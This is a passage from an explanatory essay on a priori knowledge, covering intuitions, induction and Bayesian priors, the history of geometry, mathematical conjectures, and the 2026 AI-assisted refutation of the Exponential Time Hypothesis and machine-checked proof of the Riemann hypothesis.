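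Wright largely agrees, but he uses a different example because he doubts that picturing one shade could tell Norman about all the others. Norman pictures a square, turns it by 45 degrees, sees that it now looks like a diamond, and concludes that all squares are diamonds. This is reasonable only if the square he pictured is typical. Wright thinks that Norman may not need to assume this as a premise, as long as he does not doubt it. If he did doubt it, he could reassure himself by thinking, whereas if he doubted that the volumes of *Who's Who* share a colour, he would have to visit a library or call the publisher.

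Schechter finds a difference that does not depend on general claims. Suppose Norman gets strong but misleading evidence that he only dreamed his training with the word "crimson". He may no longer know what other people call crimson, but he can still picture the colour and see that it is a shade of red. But if he learns that he only dreamed of seeing *Who's Who*, he no longer has any reason to think that real volumes are red.

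These replies seem right about Norman. Two beliefs can come from similar mental processes and still be justified in different ways, so similar processes alone do not make the difference between a priori and empirical knowledge superficial. But the replies do not show that people have a special faculty of insight. They also leave open how Norman knows that one imagined square can stand for all squares, which Wright admits is mysterious.

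Williamson thinks that the imagined example only has to be typical, and that Norman does not have to check that it is. "This example is typical of all squares" is itself a general claim, so checking it first would require another example, and so on without end. Dogramaci, in a review of *The A Priori in Philosophy*, objects that generalising without this check would allow absurd conclusions. Suppose that 99% of children like chocolate and that Joey is a child. We can reasonably conclude that Joey likes chocolate. If we could then generalise from Joey, we would conclude that whenever 99% of children like chocolate, all of them do.

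Dogramaci thinks people may generalise only if they have reason to believe that their reasoning works in every case. To avoid Williamson's regress, he holds that people have immediate justification for some general principles of logic. This is close to what BonJour calls rational insight, though it does not explain why the principles are true.

### Experiments on intuitions

Some of the evidence Casullo asked for now exists, and most of it concerns judgements about whether someone knows something. The story of the mother and the tattoo receipt is a *Gettier case*, named after Edmund Gettier, who published two such cases in 1963. Most philosophers share his intuition that the people in these cases lack knowledge.

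In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich reported that people from different cultures might have different intuitions about what counts as knowledge. They told students at an American university about Bob, who believes that his friend Jill drives an American car because she has driven a Buick for years. Bob does not know that someone has stolen the Buick, or that Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. The researchers asked the students whether Bob really knows that Jill drives an American car or only believes it.

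| Students' background | Number of students | Said that Bob "really knows" |
|---|---|---|
| Western | 66 | 26% |
| East Asian | 23 | 57% |
| Indian subcontinent | 23 | 61% |

Two of the groups were very small, and later studies did not find the difference. In 2015 Minsun Kim and Yuan Yuan, and separately Hamid Seyedsayamdost, reported repeating the experiment without finding a significant difference between cultures. In 2017 Edouard Machery, Stich and colleagues reported that participants in each of four countries, Brazil, India, Japan and the United States, tended to deny that people in Gettier cases had knowledge.

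A larger project tested whether findings in experimental philosophy replicate. Florian Cova and colleagues chose 40 studies published between 2003 and 2015, and 20 research teams in eight countries repeated them. About 70% of the studies replicated. The 2001 study was too early to be in the sample, so this figure does not include its failure to replicate.

The 70% measures the reliability of the experiments, not of intuitions. Some experiments in this field suggest that people's judgements depend on things that should not matter, such as the order in which they read the cases. When such a result replicates, it counts *against* trusting intuition.

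The later studies remove one reason to distrust the Gettier intuition. If cultures had disagreed, at least one would have been wrong, unless they meant different things by "know". But agreement does not show that everyone is right, because people can share a bias, as when an optical illusion fools nearly everyone.

Alvin Goldman suggests that agreement can be good evidence under certain conditions. According to Dogramaci, Goldman relies on a theorem about juries by the Marquis de Condorcet. Suppose 101 people answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98% of the time, but if each person's chance is only 40%, it will be wrong about 98% of the time. Philosophers may not answer independently either, since they choose who joins the profession and may prefer students who share the usual intuitions.

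According to Dogramaci, Jonathan Ichikawa and Weinberg argue that philosophy does not become an empirical subject just because experiments can undermine philosophers' intuitions. They say that evidence of a drug that impairs reasoning would undermine mathematical beliefs too, and nobody concludes that mathematics is empirical. John Hawthorne imagined a similar case, a gas that makes false claims seem obvious. He argued that someone who avoids the gas by luck may not know even that all bachelors are men, because he could so easily have been wrong. In *Articulating the A Priori–A Posteriori Distinction*, Casullo answers that the person's belief could still be justified a priori, just as a driver can have good reason to believe that he sees a barn in an area where he could easily have hallucinated one.

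To use Condorcet's theorem, Goldman would need evidence that people's intuitions are right more often than chance. People can get such evidence for arithmetic by counting, but nobody has a comparable way to check whether Bob really knows what Jill drives. Casullo's proposal is therefore most promising for arithmetic and simple geometry, and much harder to carry out for the intuitions philosophers disagree about.

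## What empirical science takes from reasoning alone

Scientists who distrust rational insight still need more than their observations. Astronomers who predict tomorrow's sunrise have observed only past ones, so they need some reason to expect the future to resemble the past. Hume argued that neither reasoning nor experience can provide one.

### Hume's problem of induction

In *The Problem of Induction*, Henderson sets out the argument using Hume's example of bread. The bread we have eaten so far has nourished us, so we expect the next loaf to do the same. We seem to rely on the principle that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. By Hume's test, nobody can prove this principle a priori, because we can suppose without contradiction that the next loaf will be poisonous. Nor can we prove it from experience, because arguing that the principle will hold tomorrow since it has held so far already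 assumes that tomorrow will resemble the past.

Hume did not expect anyone to stop making such inferences, which he attributed to habit. The circularity is still a serious problem, because people could defend a silly rule in the same way. A later edition of *The Problem of Induction* discusses *counterinduction*, the rule of expecting the opposite of what has usually happened. The rule has usually failed, so someone who follows it should expect it to succeed next time.

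Elliott Sober thinks Hume made a logical mistake. Even if every inference from experience needs some assumption, it does not follow that they all need the same one, just as every child has a mother but no one woman is the mother of every child. A baker assumes that flour from the same mill is much the same from week to week, while an astronomer assumes that nothing is about to knock the Earth out of its orbit. Sober's view is closer to how research works, but it replaces Hume's circle with a regress. The baker's assumption rests on earlier experience, which supports it only with the help of a further assumption.

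Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, accepted Hume's argument and looked for a practical reason to rely on experience. If an event has a stable long-run frequency, anyone who keeps adjusting her estimate to the frequency observed so far will eventually get close to it, and if there is no stable frequency, no method will find one. Reichenbach compared this to a doctor who does not know whether an operation will save a patient, but knows that nothing else could. However, many other rules also reach the right frequency eventually, and they can give different predictions for tomorrow.

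### Green and grue

In 1955 the American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that it is not even clear what it means for the future to resemble the past. We can call an object *grue* if it is green and observed before 2100, or blue and not observed before then. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue. If we conclude that all emeralds are green, we expect those first dug up in 2101 to be green, but if we conclude that all emeralds are grue, we expect them to be blue.

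Whether a color word's definition mentions a date depends on which words we start with, so the date in the definition of "grue" doesn't show that the word is artificial. Suppose some people grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which applies to blue things observed before 2100 and to green things not observed before then. They would have to explain "green" as "grue if observed before 2100, and otherwise bleen", so our word would seem to them to mention a date.

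Nobody expects blue emeralds, and people often know which patterns will continue. A woman of 39 has been under 40 on every birthday so far, but she does not expect to be under 40 on the next, because she knows how ages work. We also know that a crystal's colour depends on its chemistry, not on when someone finds it. But the evidence for this also comes from past observations, so Goodman could invent a rival to this claim in the same way.

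### How much the priors contribute

Bayesians can express this in numbers. Suppose a coin is either fair or weighted so that it lands heads 80% of the time. Ann thinks the two possibilities are equally likely. Ben has handled thousands of coins and puts the prior probability that this one is weighted at only 1%. They then watch the same tosses.

| Result | How many times likelier if the coin is weighted | Ann's probability that it is weighted | Ben's probability that it is weighted |
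|---|---|---|---|
| No tosses yet | – | 50% | 1% |
| 8 heads in 10 | 6.9 | 87% | 6% |
| 16 heads in 20 | 47 | 98% | 32% |
| 40 heads in 50 | about 15,000 | 99.99% | 99.4% |

After ten tosses, Ann is fairly confident that the coin is weighted and Ben is fairly confident that it is fair, although neither has made a mistake. By Bayes's rule, each multiplies their odds that the coin is weighted by the number in the second column. Ben started with odds of 1 to 99, so he needs evidence that is more than 99 times as likely if the coin is weighted as if it is fair before he thinks the coin is probably weighted. Ann's odds are always 99 times Ben's, but after fifty tosses the evidence is so strong that the difference hardly matters.

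They come to agree partly because they both assume that there are only two possibilities and that the coin will not change halfway through.

More evidence does not always lead people to agree. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and found before 2100, or blue and not found before then. Whether all emeralds are green or all are grue, every emerald found before 2100 will be green, so each new one leaves the odds between the two hypotheses unchanged. If one person thinks "green" a million times likelier than "grue" and another thinks them equally likely, both will still think so in 2099, because their verdicts on this question come entirely from their priors.

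### The no-free-lunch theorems

In the 1990s the computer scientist David Wolpert proved several results about methods of learning from data, now called *no-free-lunch theorems*. He took them to show that all such methods are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the idea with someone who predicts each morning whether her oatmeal will be tasty, based only on how it was on earlier days. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible methods of prediction. Every method gets all three days right in one history, two right in three histories, one right in another three, and none right in the last. So if all eight histories are equally likely, every method is right half the time on average, including counterinduction, which predicts the opposite of what earlier days suggest.

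But giving the eight histories equal probability amounts to assuming that nobody can learn anything. After two tasty breakfasts, the only histories left are "tasty, tasty, tasty" and "tasty, tasty, not tasty", so the chance of a third tasty breakfast is still 50%. (Popper made a similar assumption when he treated the colours of ravens as independent.) Wolpert replied that other assumptions favour one method as often as another, but this again gives equal weight to all possibilities. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say he needs to justify this assumption, and he has not done so.

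A weaker result holds without the assumption. For any method that uses only the data, there is a possible situation in which it does badly and another method does well. This result makes the a priori half of Hume's argument more precise and extends it to every fixed rule for turning data into predictions. It does not show that all methods do equally well in the actual world, or that nobody could have evidence about which do better.

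Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that many standard methods require the user to state her assumptions. Bayes's rule, for example, can't be applied without a prior. Mathematicians can prove that such a method does well if the assumptions are true. This proof is a good reason to prefer the method to one that wastes the same information, but the user still has to defend her assumptions.

### Where do priors come from?

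One suggestion is that people can work out the right priors a priori, by giving equal probability to possibilities when they have no reason to prefer one. But this *principle of indifference* can give different probabilities depending on how the possibilities are listed. In the oatmeal example, treating all histories as equally likely gives a 50% chance of a third tasty breakfast after two tasty ones. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace would instead have treated every long-run *proportion* of tasty breakfasts as equally likely, which gives 75%.

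Michael Huemer proposes a partial remedy in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* (2009), which is to apply the principle to whatever is most basic in the order of explanation. This seems to favour Laplace, since the kitchen's general tendency to make good oatmeal helps to explain the sequence of breakfasts, and not the other way round. But the proposal relies on a priori judgements about what explains what, and an empiricist may not accept those either.

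Many Bayesians have given up looking for the one correct prior. Like Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, they let people start with any priors that obey the laws of probability. People then use the mathematics to work out how to change their minds, much as they use logic to work out what follows from their premises. This position is consistent, but it means someone who expects blue emeralds in 2101 has not made a mistake in reasoning.

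In practice, people get most of their priors from earlier evidence, as Ben did when he judged the coin by others he had handled. But experience cannot have provided all of his priors, since he needed one to start with. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, show that evolution does not remove the need for a starting prior. They imagine creatures born with a fixed answer to each of 19 questions, each with 19 possible answers. Every day the creatures face a new question, and those that answer wrongly die. If every combination of answers is equally common at first, the survivors of the first three days have no advantage on the fourth, when only 1 in 19 will answer correctly.

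Real organisms did not start out like this, because simple molecular mechanisms are more common than complicated ones. If nature contains many simple patterns, that may help explain why animals learn successfully. But what causes an expectation does not necessarily justify it. Innate expectations could be mistaken, and anyone who uses the evidence for evolution to defend them is already relying on some of them.

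### Knowing a contingent truth before any experience

If some starting points are justified, people may have a priori justification for claims that could have been false. John Hawthorne argued for this in 2002 with an example that Turri describes and criticises in *Contingent A Priori Knowledge*. The Explainer, a being with no body and no experiences so far, thinks about a possible course of experience, L, and works out that a physical theory, T, would best explain it. It concludes, "If I have experiences L, then T is true." This claim is contingent, because even the best explanation can be false. Hawthorne finds it plausible that if the conclusion is true, the Explainer knows it.

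The example is more interesting than Evans's sentence about the red post because the meaning of the Explainer's conclusion doesn't guarantee its truth. Schechter calls such truths *deeply* contingent, a term from Evans, who thought it would be "intolerable" for anyone to know them a priori.

Turri objects that the best explanation may not be good enough. If three theories have probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, the first is the best but is still more likely to be false than true. Turri is right, but Hawthorne can choose a case in which T is far better than its rivals. Hawthorne also needs the step from "best explanation" to "probably true" to be justified a priori. Hasan's *In Defense of Rationalism about Abductive Inference* defends the view that it is, against the objection that people have no a priori access to the relevant probabilities.

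Turri also thinks the example shows little about human beings, so he offers another. Sam considers the most unlikely event that could happen at this moment, whatever it is, and believes that it is not happening. In case several events tie, or even the least likely one is not very unlikely, she can add "if there is a single most unlikely event, and its chance is less than one in a quintillion". She seems to know this without looking, though it could have been false. But as with Evans's sentence, she learns almost nothing from it about what is going on around her.

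The coin gives a better reason to take Hawthorne seriously. Suppose Ann will be 99.99% sure that the coin is weighted if she sees 40 heads in 50 tosses. It follows mathematically that, before the first toss, she is already at least that sure of the contingent claim "either I won't see 40 heads in 50 tosses, or the coin is weighted". Ann's confidence may come from past experience with coins, but the same reasoning applies to the priors a person has before any experience. She cannot learn from experience by Bayes's rule unless she is already confident of some contingent claims of this kind. It is hard to see how her later conclusions could be justified if those first priors were not, and any justification for the first priors must be a priori because they precede experience. This is a strong argument for a priori *justification* of contingent claims, although it does not explain where the justification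 comes from.

### What happened to Euclid's geometry

Kant's best example of synthetic a priori knowledge was geometry. One of Euclid's axioms implies that, given a line and a point not on it, exactly one parallel to the line passes through the point. Around 1830 János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky independently published geometries with many such parallels, in which the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees. In 1868 Eugenio Beltrami showed how to represent such a geometry on a curved surface in Euclidean space. These results did not refute Kant. He claimed that people can only experience objects in a space that fits Euclid's axioms, but he thought geometry was synthetic and so never claimed that denying it was contradictory.

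In 1915 Einstein completed general relativity, in which matter curves space and time. He used it to predict that starlight passing the edge of the Sun would bend by about 1.75 arcseconds, roughly twice the figure he had calculated in 1911, when he still assumed that space was Euclidean. Measurements during the 1919 eclipse favoured the larger figure.

Poincaré pointed out that physicists could keep Euclid's geometry, whatever they measured, by supposing that some force bends light and changes the length of every ruler. This force would have to affect all materials equally and be undetectable in any other way. Most physicists prefer to say that space is curved.

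Euclid's theorems still follow from his axioms, and physicists still use them wherever gravity is weak. But physicists gave up the claim that physical space fits the axioms exactly. Kant may have had an a priori justification for that claim that later evidence defeated. But people may also have trusted Euclid partly because his geometry had always worked for fields and buildings, which are too small for anyone to notice that space departs from his axioms.

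### Principles that make testing possible

Reichenbach, who had attended Einstein's lectures on relativity in Berlin, argued in a 1920 book that Kant had conflated two ideas of the a priori. The first is that a principle is true for all time, which relativity had shown to be wrong for geometry. The second is that a principle is *constitutive*, meaning that scientists need it before they can connect a theory with observations. Reichenbach kept the second idea but allowed constitutive principles to change, and he soon began calling them conventions instead. The American philosopher Michael Friedman revived the view in *Dynamics of Reason* (2001).

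Friedman's main example is Newton's physics. To test the law of gravitation, an astronomer has to work out the force on a planet from its acceleration. She needs mathematics to describe an acceleration that changes from moment to moment, and she has to decide what to measure it against. Measured against the spinning Earth, the distant stars move in huge circles every day, though no force is pulling them. By Newton's laws of motion, a body with no force acting on it moves in a straight line at constant speed, so she has to measure acceleration from a point of view in which every acceleration is due to a force. Without the laws of motion, or something in their place, she can't use the law of gravitation to predict what she will see.

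The law of gravitation depends on the laws of motion, but not the reverse. When Asaph Hall suggested a slightly different law of gravitation to explain Mercury's orbit, he kept the laws of motion and used them to work out what his law implied.

In Friedman's view, Einstein replaced the constitutive principles as well as the law of gravitation. Before he could state his new equations for gravity, Einstein needed Bernhard Riemann's geometry of curved spaces and the *principle of equivalence*, by which a person in a falling lift cannot tell by any experiment inside it whether she is falling or floating far out in space.

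Allowing the principles to change also avoids an objection Popper made to Kant. Samra, in *Popper on the A Priori*, quotes him asking why, if the human mind imposes Newton's laws on nature, nobody discovered them before Newton. Samra answers that Kant was describing what scientific knowledge requires, and that people can meet those requirements without discovering the science. In any case, the objection does not affect Friedman, because he thinks people have to invent constitutive principles.

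### Are these principles just more central?

A follower of Quine can accept this history but deny that it shows the principles are special. The laws of motion were close to the centre of the web of belief, so physicists were slow to give them up. They eventually did, partly because of observations, and the theory that replaced them had to pass tests as a whole.

Stump grants in *Conceptual Change and the Philosophy of Science* that constitutive principles are ultimately empirical, but argues that Quine missed an asymmetry. Scientists cannot state some of their claims, let alone test them, until they have adopted others. A belief can be hard to give up without playing this role. Hardly anyone would give up the belief that there were horses in ancient Rome, but no physicist needs it to state the law of gravitation. Stump and Friedman are right that Quine's image of a centre and an edge leaves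 out this asymmetry.

The asymmetry helps to explain why the oddity in Mercury's orbit did not lead astronomers straight to Einstein's theory. Before Einstein proposed his new principles, they could not state the theory that would explain it. In Quine's picture, the delay looks like mere reluctance to make a large change.

It matters much less to whether people can know about the physical world without observation, because a principle can be constitutive and still rest on evidence. In one of Stump's own examples, a biologist opens a new box of sterile dishes, finds something growing in one, and throws that dish away as contaminated, without considering that life may have arisen in it from non-living matter. She has to rule that out before she can begin her experiment, but biologists only became entitled to do so because Louis Pasteur and others had tested the idea. Newton, too, appealed to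 experiments with pendulums and colliding bodies to support his laws of motion.

Scientists' need for a principle is a reason to adopt it, but it is not evidence that the principle is true. Astronomers needed Newton's laws of motion for two centuries, and the laws turned out to be only approximately correct. Riemann's theorems, by contrast, do not depend on physical evidence. He presented the main ideas of his mathematics in a lecture in 1854, when nobody had any evidence that space was curved, and his theorems would still have been true if the measurements of 1919 had contradicted Einstein's theory.

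## Mathematical proof and mathematical conjecture

Mathematics looks like the clearest case of knowledge by reasoning alone, partly because a short proof can settle infinitely many cases, which nobody could check one by one. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes starts with any finite list of primes. Multiplying them together and adding 1 gives a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any prime on the list, so none of them divides it. But every whole number above 1 has a prime factor, so the list leaves out at least one prime.

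Euclid's proof involves multiplying the primes in a list together and adding 1. If the list starts with 2 and grows by the next prime each time, the first five results are 3, 7, 31, 211 and 2,311, which are all prime. The sixth is 30,031, which is 59 × 509, so the natural guess from the first five, that the results are always prime, is wrong. This doesn't affect Euclid's proof, which doesn't require the result to be prime.

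### Conjectures that hold for a very long time

Some guesses take much longer to disprove. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that for every *n* from 2 upwards, at least half of the numbers from 1 to *n* have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three prime factors.

Franz Mertens had made a related conjecture in 1897. It concerns the whole numbers that are not divisible by a square such as 4 or 9, sorted into those with an even number of prime factors and those with an odd number. Mertens conjectured that, up to any *n* above 1, the sizes of the two groups differ by less than √*n*.

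The third example is the *logarithmic integral*, li(*x*), a formula that estimates how many primes there are up to *x*. For a million it gives about 78,628, and the true count is 78,498. The estimate is too high in every case that anyone has checked, so it seemed that it always would be.

All three conjectures are false.

| Conjecture | Holds at least up to | Who refuted it | First failure |
|---|---|---|---|
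| Pólya's | 906,150,256 | C. B. Haselgrove, 1958 | 906,150,257 |
| Mertens's | 10^16 | Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele, 1985 | Their proof shows that one exists but does not identify it |
| The prime count stays below li(*x*) | 10^19 | J. E. Littlewood, 1914 | Probably near 1.4 × 10^316 |

Littlewood's proof helps explain why small cases mislead. The prime count is usually below li(*x*), but the gap fluctuates, sometimes enough to put the prime count ahead. In his proof, the size of these fluctuations relative to the usual gap grows only as fast as the logarithm of the logarithm of the logarithm of *x*, which is about 1.3 for 10^19 and 1.9 for 10^316.

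The philosopher Alan Baker argued in 2007 that checked cases give little support to a claim about all numbers, because they are not a fair sample. Every number anyone has checked is tiny compared with almost all the numbers the claim covers. This seems right if the only evidence is a list of successes, but mathematicians often have more. For Goldbach's conjecture, 100 is the sum of two primes in 6 ways, 1,000 in 28 ways and 10,000 in 127 ways. If this growth continues, larger numbers are less likely to be exceptions.

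A trend is better evidence than a list of cases, but it can also mislead. The logarithmic integral overestimates the count of primes up to a given number by about 130 at a million, 1,700 at a billion and 38,000 at a trillion. The prime count eventually overtakes it, though anyone relying on that trend would have expected otherwise.

### Does science confirm mathematics?

Quine and Putnam thought that mathematics is also supported by its use in science. Newton's law of gravitation relates a force to two masses and the square of a distance, and it is hard to see how anyone could state it without numbers. The premises of their *indispensability argument* are that people should believe in whatever their best scientific theories require, and that those theories require numbers and sets. In *Philosophy of Logic* (1971), Putnam called it intellectually dishonest to rely on such things every day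 and deny that they exist. If the argument works, an empiricist can accept mathematics without appealing to rational insight, because the evidence for electrons is also evidence for numbers.

Elliott Sober objects that observations support a theory only against rivals that predict something different. Mercury's orbit favoured Einstein's theory over Newton's because the two theories predicted different orbits. But physicists used the same arithmetic with both, so the orbit did not favour that arithmetic over any alternative. They also don't blame arithmetic when a prediction fails, so it would be odd to credit it when one succeeds.

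Quine's preference for the least disruptive change explains why physicists don't revise arithmetic, but not why a successful prediction supports arithmetic. The indispensability argument may still be a reason to think that numbers exist. It is less convincing as an account of how people know theorems, since mathematicians accepted Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes more than two thousand years before anyone used large primes to encrypt messages.

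### How counterexamples improve a proof

Mathematicians also make mistakes about what they have proved. Imre Lakatos's main example in *Proofs and Refutations* (1976) is Leonhard Euler's formula for polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. According to the formula, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is always 2. For a cube, this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

In the early nineteenth century, Augustin-Louis Cauchy gave a proof that runs roughly as follows:

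1. Remove one face and stretch the rest out flat. The total should now be 1, because one face has gone.
2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same.
3. Remove the triangles one by one from the outside. Each removal takes away either one face and one edge, or one face, two edges and one corner, so the total again stays the same.
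4. The last triangle has 3 corners, 3 edges and 1 face, and 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, as required.

A cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, so corners minus edges plus faces equals 4 instead of the 2 in Euler's formula. One response, which Lakatos calls "monster-barring", is to say that a hollow cube is not a real polyhedron. He prefers to ask which step of the proof fails. Here the first step fails, because removing an outer face leaves the surface of the hollow as a separate piece, and nobody can stretch the two pieces into one flat sheet. Mathematicians can then claim the formula only for solids whose surfaces they can flatten in this way.

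Lakatos concluded that mathematics grows through conjecture and criticism, much as Popper thought science does. His history is good evidence that a priori justification is defeasible, but it does not show that mathematics rests on observation. Johann Hessel, who discussed the hollow cube in 1832, got the idea from a crystal with another crystal inside it, but the counterexample would have been equally good if he had only imagined the crystal.

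### Proofs that nobody can survey

Cauchy's readers could at least go through his proof for themselves. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. They reduced the problem to nearly two thousand arrangements of countries, and a computer took more than a thousand hours to check them.

In "The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance" (1979), Thomas Tymoczko argued that this changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. They had expected a proof to be *surveyable*, meaning that a person could go through all of it. Appel and Haken's argument has a gap that only the computer's results can fill, and Tymoczko thought that people accept those results as they accept the results of a well-designed experiment. He concluded that people know the four-colour theorem empirically. He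 imagined Martian mathematicians who trust a genius called Simon so much that they come to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. He thought that people have better evidence that computers are reliable, but of the same kind.

Ordinary proofs also depend on eyesight and notes, as Williamson's mathematician shows, so perhaps the computer is only another aid. Tyler Burge defended such a view in 1998 by extending his account of memory to other people and to machines. He thinks people are entitled to accept what they are told if they understand it and have no reason to doubt it. On his account, hearing the words gives them access to the claim but is not their evidence for it. If the speaker's warrant was a priori, the listener's can be too, and Burge says the same about someone who reads a computer's output. He therefore rejects the usual view that testimony is a kind of empirical evidence.

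This is plausible for someone who uses a calculator without questioning it. But mathematicians in 1976 knew that long programs often contain errors, and many wanted evidence that this one worked. Burge can answer that such evidence only removes a doubt, and that the warrant still comes from the proof. That is hard to accept when our reason to believe the result depends so heavily on the evidence. If a program prints "true" and we know nothing about who wrote it or how it works, we have hardly any reason to believe the result.

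In 2005 Georges Gonthier reduced the need for trust by writing the whole proof of the four colour theorem in a formal language, so that a small program can check every step from the axioms.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems disproved one famous conjecture and proved another. The first concerns *3-SAT*, a problem that Port, in *OpenAI tehisaru kummutas eksponentsiaalse aja hüpoteesi*, compares to planning a party. The host can invite or leave out each guest, but has to follow rules such as "invite Ann, or invite Ben, or leave out Carla". Each rule mentions three guests, and the problem is to find out whether any guest list satisfies every rule. Ten guests allow 1,024 possible lists, and 266 guests allow more lists than there are atoms in the known universe.

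In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), the conjecture that no method can avoid this kind of growth. More precisely, for some number *c* above zero, every method needs about 2^(*cn*) steps or more for *n* guests. If *c* were 0.1, every ten extra guests would at least double the work. A stronger version, SETH, is roughly the conjecture that when the rules can involve many guests, no method is much better than trying every list.

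People believed these hypotheses largely because attempts to find a faster method had failed. In Geomblog's *On "the moral hazard of complexity-theoretic assumptions"* (2016), Piotr Indyk said that he and most of the people he had asked thought SETH was true, though far from everyone agreed. Ryan Williams of MIT was a well-known sceptic about ETH. Failed attempts are weak evidence here because researchers can try only the methods they think of, which are not a fair sample of all possible methods.

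On 26 October 2026 OpenAI published a method, found by one of its models, that refutes both hypotheses. Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the number of steps is still 2 raised to a power, but one that grows only about as fast as *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*). For large enough *n*, this power is less than any fixed fraction of *n*. Anthropic released its own proof soon afterwards.

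Timing the method on real puzzles could not have revealed this. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that OpenAI's method tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses (guests and rules, in the party example). That number has 39,457 digits, and no computer could store such a puzzle, so the exceptions, as with the prime count, begin far beyond anything people could check.

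Hundreds of studies had relied on ETH. Indyk, for instance, co-authored a proof about *edit distance*, the number of single-letter changes needed to turn one text into another. With the standard method, doubling the length of both texts makes the work about four times as long. The proof shows that no method can do much better unless SETH is false. The theorem is still correct, but because SETH is false, it no longer gives a reason to think a much faster method is impossible. It does not provide such a method either, and, as Fortnow points out, a consequence of a false hypothesis may still be true.

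Daniel Lokshtanov said that about 50 of his papers might become irrelevant or need another look (NDTV, *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*). Paturi was more relaxed, and told AFP that the research built on ETH would not simply disappear (The Standard, *Shock, vindication, regret*). Both reactions make sense, because the conditional proofs are as valid as before and some of their techniques will be useful elsewhere, but readers have lost the main reason to believe the conclusions.

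But earlier that month OpenAI had released a proof of another such assumption, the *unique games conjecture*, which states that a certain kind of puzzle is hard to solve even approximately. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) lists the proof among hundreds of new results. Computer scientists had built on this conjecture in much the same way, and theorems that assumed it no longer need the assumption.

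### The Riemann hypothesis

The second conjecture dates from 1859, when Riemann studied a function, now called the zeta function, whose zeros (the points where its value is 0) determine how the primes are distributed. Some zeros are at the negative even numbers. Riemann conjectured that all the others lie on a single line in the plane of complex numbers.

By 2021 computers had checked about twelve trillion zeros and found them all on the line. Mathematicians had good reason not to treat this as conclusive, since Mertens's conjecture, which is about the same function, had also held in every case checked. Another approach was to prove something about all the zeros at once. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a Claude model raised the share of zeros proved to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Even a share of 100% would not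 have been enough, because among infinitely many zeros it allows for exceptions, just as non-squares make up 100% of whole numbers in the long run even though perfect squares exist.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a complete proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Its effect on theorems that had assumed the hypothesis was the reverse of what happened with ETH. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld had proved that *if* the Riemann hypothesis is true, then for every *x* ≥ 2,657 the prime count differs from li(*x*) by less than √*x* ln *x* / (8π). For *x* = 1,000,000, this bound is about 550, and the true difference is 130. Anyone who accepts both proofs can now drop the "if" without redoing Schoenfeld's work. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reports that there are many such results.

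### What a machine-checked proof gives its readers

Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, so nobody can read all of it. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that it was correct, after several programs had checked every step. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) also found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

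The programs that check the steps are small, and different people wrote them in different programming languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that this makes the same bug unlikely to occur in all of them. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

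A checker cannot verify that the theorem is the one people care about. In Lean's main library, for example, dividing any number by zero gives zero. This convention is harmless if everyone remembers it, but a careless definition could make a deep conjecture trivial. People therefore have to read the statement and its definitions, which are much shorter than the proof. In this case, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published a formal statement of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* before there was any proof, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to fit the proof. The communities used two programs to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly the statement in the library.

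The axioms could also be wrong, as one of Frege's was. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent formal system of this kind can prove its own consistency. One reason to trust the usual axioms is that people have used them for about a century without finding a contradiction, which is itself evidence from cases.

A reader who trusts these checks has an excellent reason to believe the Riemann hypothesis and can use it to prove other theorems. But unless Burge is right, her reason is largely empirical, like that of the user in Kripke's example who trusts a computer about a prime number. At first, this may have been true of everyone. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard observed that no human yet fully understood the proof, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The hypothesis still counts as an a priori truth if someone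 *could* know it by following a proof. Alpöge expects others to greatly simplify his proof, according to a letter quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

Other researchers posted simpler refutations of ETH within days, and Cook (2026) reported another a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. People who work through one of these understand *why* the hypothesis is false, which they could not learn from the certificate alone. Impagliazzo told AFP that the thinking behind a solution is often worth more than the solution.

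### From theorems to the world

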